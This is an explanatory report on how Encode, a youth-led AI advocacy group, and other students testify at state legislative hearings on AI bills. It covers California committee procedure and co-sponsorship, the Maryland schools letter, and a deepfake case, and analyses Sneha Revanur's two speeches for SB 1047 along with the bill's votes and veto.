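# Students and young advocates testifying at AI legislative hearings: Encode's practice

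## Committee hearings and Encode's route into them

Encode is an American nonprofit organisation that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, under the name Encode Justice, and for its first several years most of its members were high-school and college students. Part of their work has been to testify, which means telling the legislators considering a bill, on the public record, why it should pass. In the best-documented case, Revanur, then 19, spoke in Sacramento in 2024 for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models (the largest and most capable AI models of their time). She was able to testify because of the co-sponsored bill, a peculiarity of California lawmaking that requires some explanation of how a hearing runs.

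### How a hearing shares out its time

At a committee hearing in California, the legislator who introduced the bill, known as its author, presents it. Supporters and opponents speak, and the members ask questions and vote. According to the California State Senate's guide for citizens, *The Legislative Process*, the committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments, amend it and send it to another committee, or defeat it. Passage takes a majority of the committee's whole membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. A bill that costs money must also pass a fiscal committee, and once one house approves a bill, the process repeats in the other.

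Much of the persuasion happens in writing before the hearing. A committee consultant writes an analysis that explains existing law, what the bill would change and any questions it raises, and usually lists who supports and opposes it. The guide advises supporters to send the committee a letter, and notes that members do read the analyses. Such a letter counts as written testimony whether or not the writer appears at the hearing.

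Those who do appear get very little time. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April 2024, the chair, Thomas Umberg, allowed each side two "primary witnesses", with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Other committees call them "lead witnesses", which is the more common and clearer term. Everyone else could then come to the microphone, but only to give a name, an affiliation and a position, which legislators call "me too" testimony. Committee members then asked questions and made comments. Anyone who had more to say could write to the committee. The Assembly Elections Committee had similar rules that June, with a maximum of two primary witnesses and an online portal for letters.

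So witnesses from outside the legislature have about eight minutes in total to argue for and against a bill. The first bill heard that April afternoon, SB 1095, would have made it easier for homeowners to replace gas appliances with electric ones. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, introduced two lead witnesses, one from the regional air-quality agency that had sponsored the bill and one from a coalition that promotes electric buildings. Five more people then gave their names and said they supported the bill. Senator Anna Caballero asked whether the state housing department would still need emergency regulations now that the bill's dates had moved. Becker answered briefly and brought in his witnesses, and the man from the air agency explained that the department's staff had put their normal timetable at about 18 months, which the new date allowed for. The bill passed 8–0. Lead witnesses get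 only two minutes to speak, but they can also help answer members' questions before the vote, which may matter more than the speech.

SB 1047 came up later the same day. Umberg called it one of the most important bills of the year and acknowledged that people had asked him to allow more testimony, but he kept to two witnesses a side. He said that this was the first step of a long journey and that the committee would welcome written material.

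In Congress, by contrast, the committee invites the witnesses, usually as a small panel, and there is no open microphone. The vote on a bill normally comes at a separate meeting. Committees do invite advocacy groups. Richman (2026), in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*, describes an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, addressing a House Homeland Security subcommittee in June 2026. A student group that isn't invited can do little more than send in a statement or lobby members' offices.

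### From a bail referendum to frontier models

Encode began with a campaign against algorithmic risk assessment in California's bail system, rather than with work on frontier models. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail, which defendants pay to go free before trial, with an algorithmic assessment of each defendant's risk. The bail industry forced a referendum, Proposition 25, on whether the law should take effect. Revanur, a high-school student in San Jose, had read an article about racial bias in criminal-justice software and noticed that hardly any young people were involved in the campaign against the measure, according to a later report in The Williams Record, the student newspaper of Williams College. She recruited her friends. One early volunteer, a high-school student in Virginia, saw her Instagram posts and began phoning California voters, according to The Christian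 Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* (June 2021).

In November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected the measure, and cash bail stayed. Encode Justice has said it helped to defeat the measure, which is fair if the claim is read modestly, since the students were a small part of a large and rather odd alliance. A trade association of bail companies had organised the repeal effort, and the California NAACP and Human Rights Watch also opposed the law, arguing that the algorithms could be racially biased.

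The original ten friends and classmates decided to carry on, and by June 2021 the group had grown to more than a dozen chapters, whose members ran weekend phone banks to lobby officials and had met more than 20 elected politicians. The Williams Record reported 600 student members in May 2023. In January 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in its *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"*, reported 900 members in 30 countries, and by June EFF reported over 1,000 across more than 40 American states and 30 countries. A press release from late 2024, on the same page as Encode's *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, claimed 1,300. These look like the organisation's own counts, and they don't show how many members were active in any given month.

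The chapters largely ran themselves. One high-school student, interviewed by Boston University, oversaw more than 40 of them and had also lobbied congressional offices in person. The North Carolina chapter, described in the same EFF interview, held workshops and wrote a policy memo for legislators. It lobbied the Cary city council to adopt a model bill on police surveillance, and the state legislature to pass one on social media addiction and young people's data. It also collected student testimonials about surveillance in schools.

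All this belonged to the organisation's first set of concerns, which were bias, privacy and surveillance. By 2023 it had added social media and the loss of jobs. Revanur's own views moved further, as she explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2020 she expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, and she worried that people would overrate inadequate systems and defer to their biased or unreliable outputs. Friends argued that much more capable systems were the greater threat, but they did not convince her. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in her first year at college, and using language models every day persuaded her that she had been wrong to be sceptical about AI's capabilities. She now fears that society underestimates what AI will be able to do, up to and including a loss of human control.

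The organisation kept its older causes. On its homepage from the period, it presented the choice between present harms and future catastrophe as a false one and promised to work on both. But the shift changed what a young member could say to a committee. A student can describe from experience the software that monitored her during an exam, whereas a witness of any age who testifies about catastrophes caused by frontier models has to argue from forecasts and expert opinion, because nobody has lived through one.

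The organisation's name also changed gradually, from Encode Justice to Encode. Revanur appeared before the Judiciary Committee in April 2024 as the leader of Encode Justice. A press release of 24 October 2024 uses "Encode", while the late-2024 release with the figure of 1,300 members uses both names in the same paragraph. In its late-December court brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, Encode (2024) used the short name throughout and still described itself as youth-led. The top of its 2026 homepage no longer includes that description and instead calls Encode "a small advocacy team", with ten named staff.

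### What co-sponsoring a bill gives an outside group

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it, but in California that legislator is called the author, and a sponsor is the individual or group that brought the author the idea or the wording (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). Groups that share this role are co-sponsors. SB 1047 had three: Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action.

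Well before any hearing, someone has to persuade a legislator to take on the bill. The idea can come from anyone, according to the Senate's guide. The Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's drafting lawyers, then turns the proposal into a bill, even if the sponsor has already written the full text. After that, the legislator's staff do much of the work. They complete the committee's paperwork, write talking points, look for supporters and deal with opponents. Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, lists these tasks in reply to the complaint that sponsors "call all of the shots". He has an obvious interest in rebutting that complaint, but his list accurately describes what the staff do.

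The committee's paperwork is also where the outside group first appears. One Senate committee's rules require the author's office to return a worksheet naming any sponsor whom staff may contact about the bill, so the sponsor usually appears in the committee's analysis. Co-sponsorship is an informal understanding between a group and a bill's author. The public broadcaster KQED found that bills do not name their sponsors, that committee staff learn of them from what legislators volunteer, and that neither house had a rule requiring anyone to disclose them.

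The main benefit of the understanding is a part in the negotiations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the interviewer asked Revanur whether she could have shaped bills better as a legislator's aide, since campaigners are not present when the details are settled. She replied that in California they can be. As a co-sponsor of SB 1047 and then of SB 53, the narrower law on frontier models that followed it in 2025, Encode was "in the room for a lot of those negotiations". She thinks organisations seldom get that position in other states. She added that many of the decisions lay with Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both bills.

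Revanur's main example concerns models that a company uses internally and has not released. Industry lobbyists wanted SB 53 to exclude these models. Encode argued for including them, and the final law gives lab employees a secure channel for reporting those models' risks to the state government. Revanur credits this mainly to hard bargaining by her own side. This is a participant's account, and other people were bargaining too, but it is specific, and she openly acknowledges that the same talks removed a third-party audit requirement she considered central to the bill.

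This work leads to a place at the witness table. Under the guide, anyone who plans to testify should notify the bill's author, who brings the lead witnesses. On 2 April Wiener introduced Revanur and Nathan Calvin, then of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and now Encode's general counsel, and identified both organisations as sponsors. An author has good reason to choose such witnesses, because someone who helped negotiate a bill can defend it and answer a question like Caballero's. However, at least one Assembly committee does not let a lobbyist or sponsor present a bill in the author's absence, so a co-sponsor can appear there only as a witness.

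The bill's author chooses the lead witnesses, and a co-sponsor has a strong claim to a slot but no guarantee of one. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors and only two slots, so the third co-sponsor's representative, Teri Olle, had to use the open microphone, where she gave her name, her organisation and its strong support in a single sentence. Co-sponsorship isn't strictly necessary either. At the same hearing, Senator Susan Eggman brought two lead witnesses for a bill on psychiatric beds, one speaking for psychiatrists and one for a mental-health charity, and introduced neither as a sponsor.

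Sponsored bills are also more likely to become law. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* reports that 67 per cent of bills with a listed sponsor became law in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43 per cent of all bills. Some of that gap must exist because experienced groups put their effort into bills that can pass. A governor can still veto a sponsored bill, as Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047 after it passed both houses.

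A student chapter that supports a bill but has no part in sponsoring it can send a letter or go to the capitol. A letter has room for a proper argument and, if it arrives in time, may put the chapter's name on the list of supporters in the analysis. Members who attend the hearing should keep their schedules flexible, according to the guide, because an author may postpone a bill at the last minute or the committee may run out of time. At the microphone, they may say only who they are and that they are in favour. Umberg had been blunt that he would permit nothing more. Only two people spoke in support of SB 1047 this way in April, Olle and a representative of the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk, and neither was allowed to give a reason. A student who wants to tell legislators about something that happened at her own school can do so in a letter, but to describe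 it at the hearing she needs an author to give her one of the two testimony slots.

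## Students testifying about schools and harms they know

Students have one clear advantage over most lobbyists as witnesses on AI bills. They sit in the classrooms that a bill on schools would regulate, and they know teenagers whom deepfakes and chatbots have hurt. The natural way to use that advantage is personal-experience testimony, which draws on what the witness has lived through or seen rather than on technical or legal expertise. Encode's members have had chances to give such testimony, but their 2024 letter to the Maryland Senate included little of it.

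### The Maryland letter

Maryland's SB 979 would have required the state education department to write guidelines on AI for county school boards, and each board to appoint an employee to oversee AI use. Encode Justice's DMV chapter, which covered the District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia, sent the committee a short statement of support. In *SB0979 Testimony*, Bhatt and Garrabrant write as members of a group of high-school and college students who have "witnessed firsthand" what AI has done in their schools.

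They complain that teachers and students had no standard rules to follow, which left the students "feeling unprepared" for the future, but they never say what they witnessed. Most of the remaining text describes the bill, which would have the department work with the governor's AI subcabinet, require evidence-based guidelines, and include protections for privacy and against discrimination.

The senators already had a better summary of the bill in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), and the students' version is noticeably weaker on one point. According to the note, the state's policies would have to ensure that AI systems used by school boards did not collect personal information from students and staff. Bhatt and Garrabrant tell the committee that such information would be "handled responsibly and with consent", which is a much looser rule.

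Two students couldn't cite a large membership or a budget analysis, but they could have offered the committee something nobody else did by describing a specific school with no rules on AI. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) lists letters from the state education department, the association of school boards, the main teachers' union and a foundation that supports a museum of cryptology. The union's representative, Lamb (2024), opened *Senate Bill 979* by noting the union's 75,000 members. Analysts had estimated the bill's cost, starting with $119,515 in the first year for one AI specialist at the department.

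Suppose one of them had written about two teachers who set opposite rules on AI for the same kind of essay, and a classmate who got into trouble for following the wrong one. A senator could have asked the school boards whether the proposed guidelines would have prevented that. Baltimore's school system had told the analysts that it already had staff exploring how to use AI and could carry out the bill without new money. A student from Baltimore could have said whether any of that work had reached her classes.

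In October 2025, an AI system at a Maryland high school mistook a Black student's bag of chips for a gun, and the teenager was handcuffed on the ground while police searched him. The Seattle Medium reports that Derick Harris, who helped draft a Washington State bill on AI in schools, gave this as one of his reasons for seeking a law. The incident happened too late for the DMV chapter to use, but it is the kind of evidence the letter lacks, because people across the country can check it and ask which rule would have prevented it.

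The chapter apparently testified only in writing. The witness list includes a file under Bhatt's name and marks only the bill's author, Senator Katie Fry Hester, for oral testimony. The legislature's history of SB 979, the Maryland General Assembly's *Education* (2024), lists the 6 March hearing as the last action, though the letter is not much to blame for that. A companion bill passed the House by 134 votes to 5 and then went to the same Senate committee, according to the Maryland General Assembly (2024). Maryland has since enacted statewide guidelines under another law, the AI Ready Schools Act, as Praise Baltimore reports.

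### A friend's deepfake, told in two minutes

Harveer Saini came closer to using what a student knows when he testified to the California Senate's Public Safety Committee on 22 April 2025. He spoke in support of SB 11, Senator Angelique Ashby's bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Public Safety* (2025), gives his name as "Javier". The Transparency Coalition's *Big Tuesday in Sacramento* (2025) gives the correct name. Rob Eleveld, co-founder of that advocacy group, was the other lead witness.

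Saini was a junior at Dublin High School and led the National AI Youth Council, a youth-run group that campaigns for AI regulation. He spoke for about 300 words, roughly what two minutes allows. Like the Maryland students, he said he had "witnessed firsthand" what the technology does, but unlike them he described what he had seen. Deepfake impersonations of one of his closest friends spread online for weeks, and he watched her fall into severe depression and could do nothing to help.

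That story took up about 60 of his 300 words. Saini spent much of the rest on general support for the bill and two statistics. The first was that 53 per cent of people aged 13 to 20 who had created deepfake imagery found the tools through a search engine. The Transparency Coalition's version of the quotation leaves out the words about having created such imagery, so the figure seems to describe young people in general. The second was that one teenager in ten knows someone who has been the target of a nude deepfake. This doesn't mean that one in ten has been a target, since a whole class may know the same victim.

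Eleveld and Saini were the two lead witnesses. Eleveld, who had spent 25 years in the technology business, described the scale of the problem and went through the bill's provisions. Saini described what a deepfake does to someone at school. Nobody on the other side disputed this. The California Chamber of Commerce's representative said her members did not object to the bill's intent, but they objected to a warning it would require on deepfake tools. They wanted the requirement to apply to tools offered to consumers, not to tools one business supplied to another. They also wanted the warning to refer to unlawful use, because the bill did not define "misuse".

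The senators took up that dispute immediately. Kelly Seyarto asked Ashby why the bill had opponents now when it had none the year before, and whether she would work with them. Ashby said she was waiting for their wording. The chair, Jesse Arreguín, thanked her for bringing the bill, and the committee passed it 6–0. No one asked Saini a question or mentioned his friend.

Robert Wynne, a state fire captain who also testified that morning, got a warmer response. He had served seven and a half years in prison, part of it in a prison fire department. He supported SB 245, which would make the state responsible for starting the process of clearing the criminal records of people who had done such work. Wynne told the senators that he had begun the process himself, found the legal procedure complicated and slow, and still had his record. Each detail matched a step that former prisoners would no longer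 have to take under the bill. Anna Caballero called the testimony "very moving", and Lena Gonzalez told Wynne and his fellow witness that they had done a great job of explaining why the state needed the bill. No one spoke against SB 245, so the members had little else to discuss. Even so, Wynne's experience explained more than Saini's, which showed why someone might want a bill but not how it would work.

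Saini could have made that connection. He knew how easily students found these tools, and the disputed warning would have appeared where a user types a request. He was better placed than anyone else in the room to say whether his classmates would have read it, or cared. The bill passed the Senate 38–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB11* (2025), and then cleared the Assembly, but the governor vetoed it in October. The consumer warning was the reason, according to a later California State Assembly analysis of a similar bill that leaves the warning out.

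At a June 2026 hearing on SB 1050, which would require advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, the legislator presenting the bill named the Council among its supporters, along with the state's labour federation and Common Sense Media. She brought a union representative to testify, according to CalMatters.

### Chatbots and the problem of outliers

By 2026 many states were considering rules for companion chatbots, which are programs designed to hold ongoing, human-like conversations. Much of the public argument was about teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with these chatbots. At a Washington State hearing that January, Amy Harris of the state's technology trade association warned against "legislating based on rare, horrific outliers" (Sanford, 2026, *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*).

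The objection has some force. Evidence about ordinary use might answer it, but more accounts of the worst cases won't. Sanford cites a Common Sense Media survey in which about one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction, though a survey of use doesn't measure harm. Students can describe what that use looks like among people they know.

Anthony See, a high-school student from Prince George's County, wrote *Testimony in Support of People's AI Bill* in 2026 for SB 827, a Maryland chatbot bill. Writing on behalf of the American Youth Association, he said that chatbots had manipulated friends of his, who came to depend on them in unhealthy ways, and that scammers using AI had targeted members of his family. He also experimented with language models and found that they can encourage "unrealistic or harmful ideas".

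See's letter is more personal than the one from Encode's chapter, but it leaves out useful details, such as which chatbot he tried, what he typed and what came back. With those, any legislator could have repeated the experiment on a phone. Instead, he cites a figure from 2021, that 22 per cent of young people in Maryland had had a major depressive episode within a year. This may show that many teenagers are vulnerable, but it can't show that chatbots made them so, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

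Students in Washington State, by contrast, seem to have asked for a change to a bill. On 20 February 2026 a House committee heard testimony on the Senate's chatbot bill. According to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill* (2026), several high-school students and a representative of the state's parent-teacher association supported it but wanted a narrow exemption for classroom tools that do not simulate companionship. The summary is machine-generated and doesn't name the students. The Washington State Legislature's *Committee Schedules* (2026) confirms the date and the bill, but not who spoke.

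In March the governor signed the House version of the proposal. It excludes narrowly tailored educational tools, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The students can't take sole credit for the exemption, since the parents' association also asked for it and legislators may already have favoured it. But it was a good request for students to make, because they would lose the classroom tools if the law were too broad, and asking for an exception showed they had thought about what the bill would do.

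### Young people and Congress

No Encode student appears to have testified before a congressional committee. Published accounts of the group's federal work describe meetings with members and their staff but no hearing appearances. Only a check of every committee's witness lists could rule out such testimony.

An opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-731* describes cases of harm to students at three schools around Los Angeles, at a Florida middle school where the victims were 12 and 13, and in Texas, where a boy made sexually explicit fakes of a group of female friends. A legislator can put such cases on the record without asking any of the girls to testify.

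Sometimes an adult is the direct witness. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano told a Senate hearing about a phone call in which she heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing for help, then a man demanding a million dollars. Gizmodo reports that the voice was a deepfake and the daughter was safe on a ski trip. Because DeStefano had taken the call, the committee lost nothing by hearing from her instead of her daughter.

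### Preparation and the care owed to minors

Very little is known about how Encode has prepared young people to testify. The We Are Family Foundation's *Sneha Revanur*, a profile of Encode's founder at 16, credits her with training the group's youth lobbyists, who had met more than 50 local, state and federal lawmakers, but it doesn't describe the training. Lobbying also differs from testifying, since a conversation in an office can change subject and nobody publishes a transcript. Encode does not seem to have issued a guide to choosing a story, keeping to time, answering questions or protecting a minor who describes abuse. There is also no evidence that anyone coached the Maryland students or Saini.

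Some of the difficulties are practical. The Maryland hearing began at one o'clock on a Wednesday, Saini's was on a Tuesday morning, and the one in Washington State started at 10:30 on a Friday, all during a normal school day. Washington allowed remote testimony, which at least spares a student the trip. Saini appeared in person, and the chair told him and Eleveld only the time limit and how to turn on the microphone.

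Publicity is a more serious concern because Maryland posts written testimony online. See's letter gives his full name, county, high school and middle school. Saini did not name his friend, but he named himself and his school and said she was one of his closest friends, which may be enough for classmates to identify her. It isn't known whether she had agreed to let him tell the story. A group that sends a student to talk about someone else's abuse should first make sure that person has agreed, and leave out any detail that could identify them.

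A victim can also give a statement to a committee without attending the hearing. At the hearing where Saini spoke, supporters of a bill on bail had a colleague read out the statement of a woman who had a scheduling conflict. She was an adult, but the same arrangement would suit a teenager who wanted to give her account without showing her face.

A case in Pennsylvania suggests that students can also contribute by proposing changes in policy. Police say that two boys at Lancaster Country Day School made 347 fake nude images of 59 girls, most of them students there. One of the girls, whom The Star's *Student in US who experienced 'deepest violation' from AI nudes speaks out* (2024) identifies only as a teenager at the school, said that one of the boys had been her friend for years. In November 2025, a state Senate committee held a two-hour hearing on the case while considering a bill to add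 AI-generated images to the kinds of child abuse that teachers and others must report. Experts in law, child welfare and technology testified, according to Government Technology's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Consider AI Deepfake Reporting Bill*. One of the affected students had already suggested a policy change, which News From The States reports that legislators from both parties wrote into their bills.

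## Encode's founder at the two SB 1047 hearings in 2024

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, such as a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) summarises the final text, which legislators had amended ten times since February.

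Sneha Revanur testified in support of SB 1047 twice, before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 18 June. CalMatters' page on her lists no other testimony. According to the page, each committee spent 55 minutes on the bill, and she spoke for two minutes each time.

### The speech in April

Revanur's first speech runs to about 320 words in CalMatters' transcript, and she used the first 90 or so to introduce herself and her organisation. She said she was 19 and led "a global youth movement" that she had founded in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. The movement had since spread far beyond California, she said, but the state remained at the centre of the fight for rules on AI because the biggest technology companies were based there.

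Her grievance began with social media, which she said society had failed to control. She said she had seen her peers become addicted to screens and "be nudged to suicide". This is the only harm in either speech that she reported having seen herself, and she gave it one sentence. She didn't say what her peers had been using or how a platform had pushed them, so senators had nothing to check or ask about. SB 1047 didn't regulate social media, so her point works only as an analogy. She left the senators to complete the argument, a reasonable one, that legislators had left one technology alone until it did harm and should not make the same mistake with a more powerful one.

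She gave two examples of the more powerful technology, both from OpenAI: Sora, which makes realistic video from a short written prompt, and Voice Engine, unveiled only days before, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. These examples would have suited a bill on deepfakes better than SB 1047, whose author, Senator Scott Wiener, had just told the committee that it would apply only to systems more powerful than any that then existed. The bill's list of harms began with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

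Revanur then spoke for her generation, which she said would soon inherit a future that a handful of companies were reshaping "without our knowledge or consent". It is debatable whether anyone can speak for a generation, but the claim gave her a reason to testify. Although she could not speak as the victim of a catastrophe, she could say that people her age would live with the results of AI the longest.

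She asked the senators to pass the bill urgently because Congress had stalled. She said it would set "common sense AI safety standards" and establish CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let researchers and start-ups develop large models without depending on the big companies. She presented even CalCompute as help for the young, since it would give "young innovators" a chance to compete. She told the senators that all eyes were on California and that, if they acted, "My generation will thank you for it."

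The committee's next bill, which would keep medical debt off credit reports, had a witness who had experienced the problem herself. Sonia Hayden, a state employee, said that a hospital had treated her after a car crash and forgotten to bill her insurer for one expensive test. The unpaid debt damaged her credit just as she was applying for a mortgage. A lawyer from the attorney general's office then explained the policy and cited Hayden's case as an example. SB 1047's supporters could not offer such a witness, so Nathan Calvin, who spoke after Revanur, had no similar case to cite.

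Encode also sent the committee written testimony that was very different from the speech. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for members, quotes it at some length. In the quoted passage, Encode defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, lists the testing, security and monitoring required of developers, and assures the committee that smaller start-ups would bear no burden. It does not mention young people. Encode was therefore able to make a technical case, but seems to have decided that its two minutes of speaking time were better used for something else.

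### What changed by June

By 18 June the bill had passed the Senate and gained many more opponents. Three people opposed it at the open microphone in April, and ten did in June. Two of those ten said they would reconsider if the legislature amended the bill.

The bill's requirements had also changed. The April version required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's amendments removed that step. Every developer of a large enough model would instead assess its risks after training, with compulsory outside audits from 2028. Revanur did not have to revise her description of the bill, because "common sense AI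 safety standards" was vague enough to fit both versions.

Her second speech is about 300 words long in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The introduction, the ending, and the lines about Congress and the future her generation would inherit are almost word for word the same as in April. They make up more than half of the speech, but she replaced the middle.

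Revanur dropped social media, suicide, Sora and Voice Engine from her testimony. Instead she said that trust in the largest AI companies was crumbling, that they were racing to release more powerful models without regard for the risks, and that history showed industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. The committee's analysis opens on a similar theme, with a letter from earlier that month in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that these companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Revanur did not mention the letter, though it would have supported a claim for which she offered no evidence.

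Her best new point was that the companies had already voluntarily promised to do much of what the bill required, so the legislature should write those promises into law. This argument was about the bill itself, and it was awkward for opponents because a company can hardly call safety testing impossible after promising to do it. Wiener had made the same argument minutes earlier, and the next witness made it again. Both cited promises that companies had made in South Korea a few weeks before.

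She also said the bill would clarify developers' duty of care "by building upon existing tort law", which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. This was the most disputed subject of the afternoon, though nobody asked Revanur what she had meant. Ronak Daylami, representing the Chamber of Commerce, objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. Wiener answered that an injured person could already sue a developer over far smaller harms, whereas under the bill only the attorney general could sue. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, asked whether the bill would prevent injured people from suing, and Wiener said it would not.

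Some of her new material suited the hearing less well. She accused "Big tech" of "destructive fearmongering", and large companies did oppose the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) names Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support. But the first opponent to testify ran a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego and conceded that the bill would not cover its current model. Her attack on big companies' motives did not address this opponent's fear that costs imposed on the largest developers would reach the small companies that build on their work.

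The second speech also gave members less reason to hear from a young person. In April, Revanur had asked them to protect young people and to help young innovators with a computing cluster. In June, she said the cluster would "democratize transformative innovation", a phrase any lobbyist could have used. When the committee's questions began, Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener replied that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the damage. Revanur had made a version of that argument in April, using her peers as the example, but cut it from the June speech.

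### The witnesses who made the policy case

Revanur spoke first at both hearings, and a witness for another co-sponsor then explained the policy. In April that witness was Calvin, who represented the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order, which warned that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He also told the senators that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI, had endorsed the bill's approach. He ran over his two minutes, and the chair, Thomas Umberg, told him to wrap up.

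Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action testified in June. Kagan had founded an AI start-up that helped non-profits build better donation software, which was useful experience at a hearing where opponents said the bill would hurt start-ups. Some opponents wanted to wait for an AI disaster before acting, and Kagan said the state should act to prevent one. Others said companies could not comply, and Kagan replied that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised to take similar steps. Kagan said a law was still necessary because a company that keeps a voluntary promise falls behind less careful rivals.

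Chris Painter attended both hearings to answer technical questions. He was policy director of METR, a non-profit that researches how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and he told the Assembly committee that METR takes no position on legislation. Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic risks involved and how long it took. Painter said it took less than ten weeks for the models then available and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. This may have been the most useful outside testimony that day, because it gave members a figure to weigh against the claim that the bill was unworkable.

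In April, Wiener offered Calvin as a witness to help him rebut the charge that SB 1047 favoured large companies over small ones. Umberg preferred to wait until the opponents had sent in proposed wording, so Calvin did not speak again either.

### How the members responded

Two senators took up something Revanur had said in April. Roger Niello doubted that California could prevent the dangers of AI if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. But he called one witness's remark that all eyes were on California "an important thing". If that was true, he said, a California law might serve as a model elsewhere, so he would not vote against the bill, though he was not ready to vote for it either.

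This is the only time in the two transcripts that a legislator uses Revanur's words to explain a vote. She had used the line as a flourish, and Niello took it as an answer to his own objection. Her line did not affect the outcome, because declining to vote counted the same as voting no and SB 1047 had votes to spare. It was also not Niello's only reason, since he had cited his respect for Wiener's effort when he said he would not oppose the bill.

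María Elena Durazo said that the first witness had been "very articulate" about making sure everyone moved forward together. The transcript is garbled at this point, but she probably meant Revanur, who had spoken first, because Calvin had not touched on the subject. Revanur had said little about it beyond calling for "equitable AI" and a world in which AI benefits everyone. Durazo said that millions of Californians still had no internet connection, and she pressed Wiener to be much more deliberate about who might be left out. He pointed to CalCompute, to the bill's rules on transparent pricing, and to another legislator's bill on algorithmic discrimination. Durazo had addressed Wiener, but Revanur could probably have given a good answer too, because Encode had campaigned on biased algorithms since its first year.

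Most of the 55 minutes were spent on other topics. Dave Min asked whether a state with a tight budget could hire people capable of regulating AI, and recalled how poorly California's regulators had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Umberg asked what "reasonable cause" meant, since the bill did not define it, and whether a company that was 1 per cent to blame for a disaster might have to pay all the damages. Wiener agreed to work on both issues.

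In June no member referred to Revanur, and some probably had not heard her. SB 1047 came up first, when the committee was one member short of a quorum, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took the roll only after Revanur had finished. The members' concerns were again practical. Irwin worried about finding technical staff for the new state agency, and Patterson said he had not had time to discuss the latest amendments with the people they would affect. Bauer-Kahan asked the opponents why companies that would have to meet stricter rules in Europe objected to the bill.

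This doesn't show that the members dismissed her, since neither transcript records a question to Calvin or Kagan. Later that afternoon Nancy Ooi, an undergraduate at UC Merced, testified about her own research in support of a bill to protect the earnings of children who appear in their parents' online videos. The members who commented praised the bill and its author but didn't mention Ooi or the lobbyist who testified with her.

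Opponents did not make an issue of Revanur's age at either hearing. They criticised the bill's definitions, its liability rules and its likely effect on small companies. After the April vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) published an article detailing its objections, which did not mention the supporting witnesses. Because its lobbyists had so many objections to the bill itself, they had little to gain from criticising a 19-year-old.

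### The votes and the veto

Both committees passed the bill with no votes against. In April the count was 8–0 when the senators moved on, and they left the roll open for Umberg, who had been called away. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) gives the final result as 9–0, with two members not voting, one of them presumably Niello. In June the bill had five votes by the end of the discussion, and absent members could still vote later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) gives the final count as 8–0. Patterson, Josh Hoover and Diane Dixon did not vote, and Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists all three as Republicans.

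The bill also had to get through four other committees and three floor votes. The table combines LegiScan's figures with those in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and leaves out procedural steps.

| Date (2024) | Vote | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee (Revanur testified) | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
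| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (Revanur testified) | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, accepting the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

These figures are no evidence that Revanur's testimony changed a result. The bill passed comfortably both in committees where she spoke and in others, and votes against it increased over the summer.

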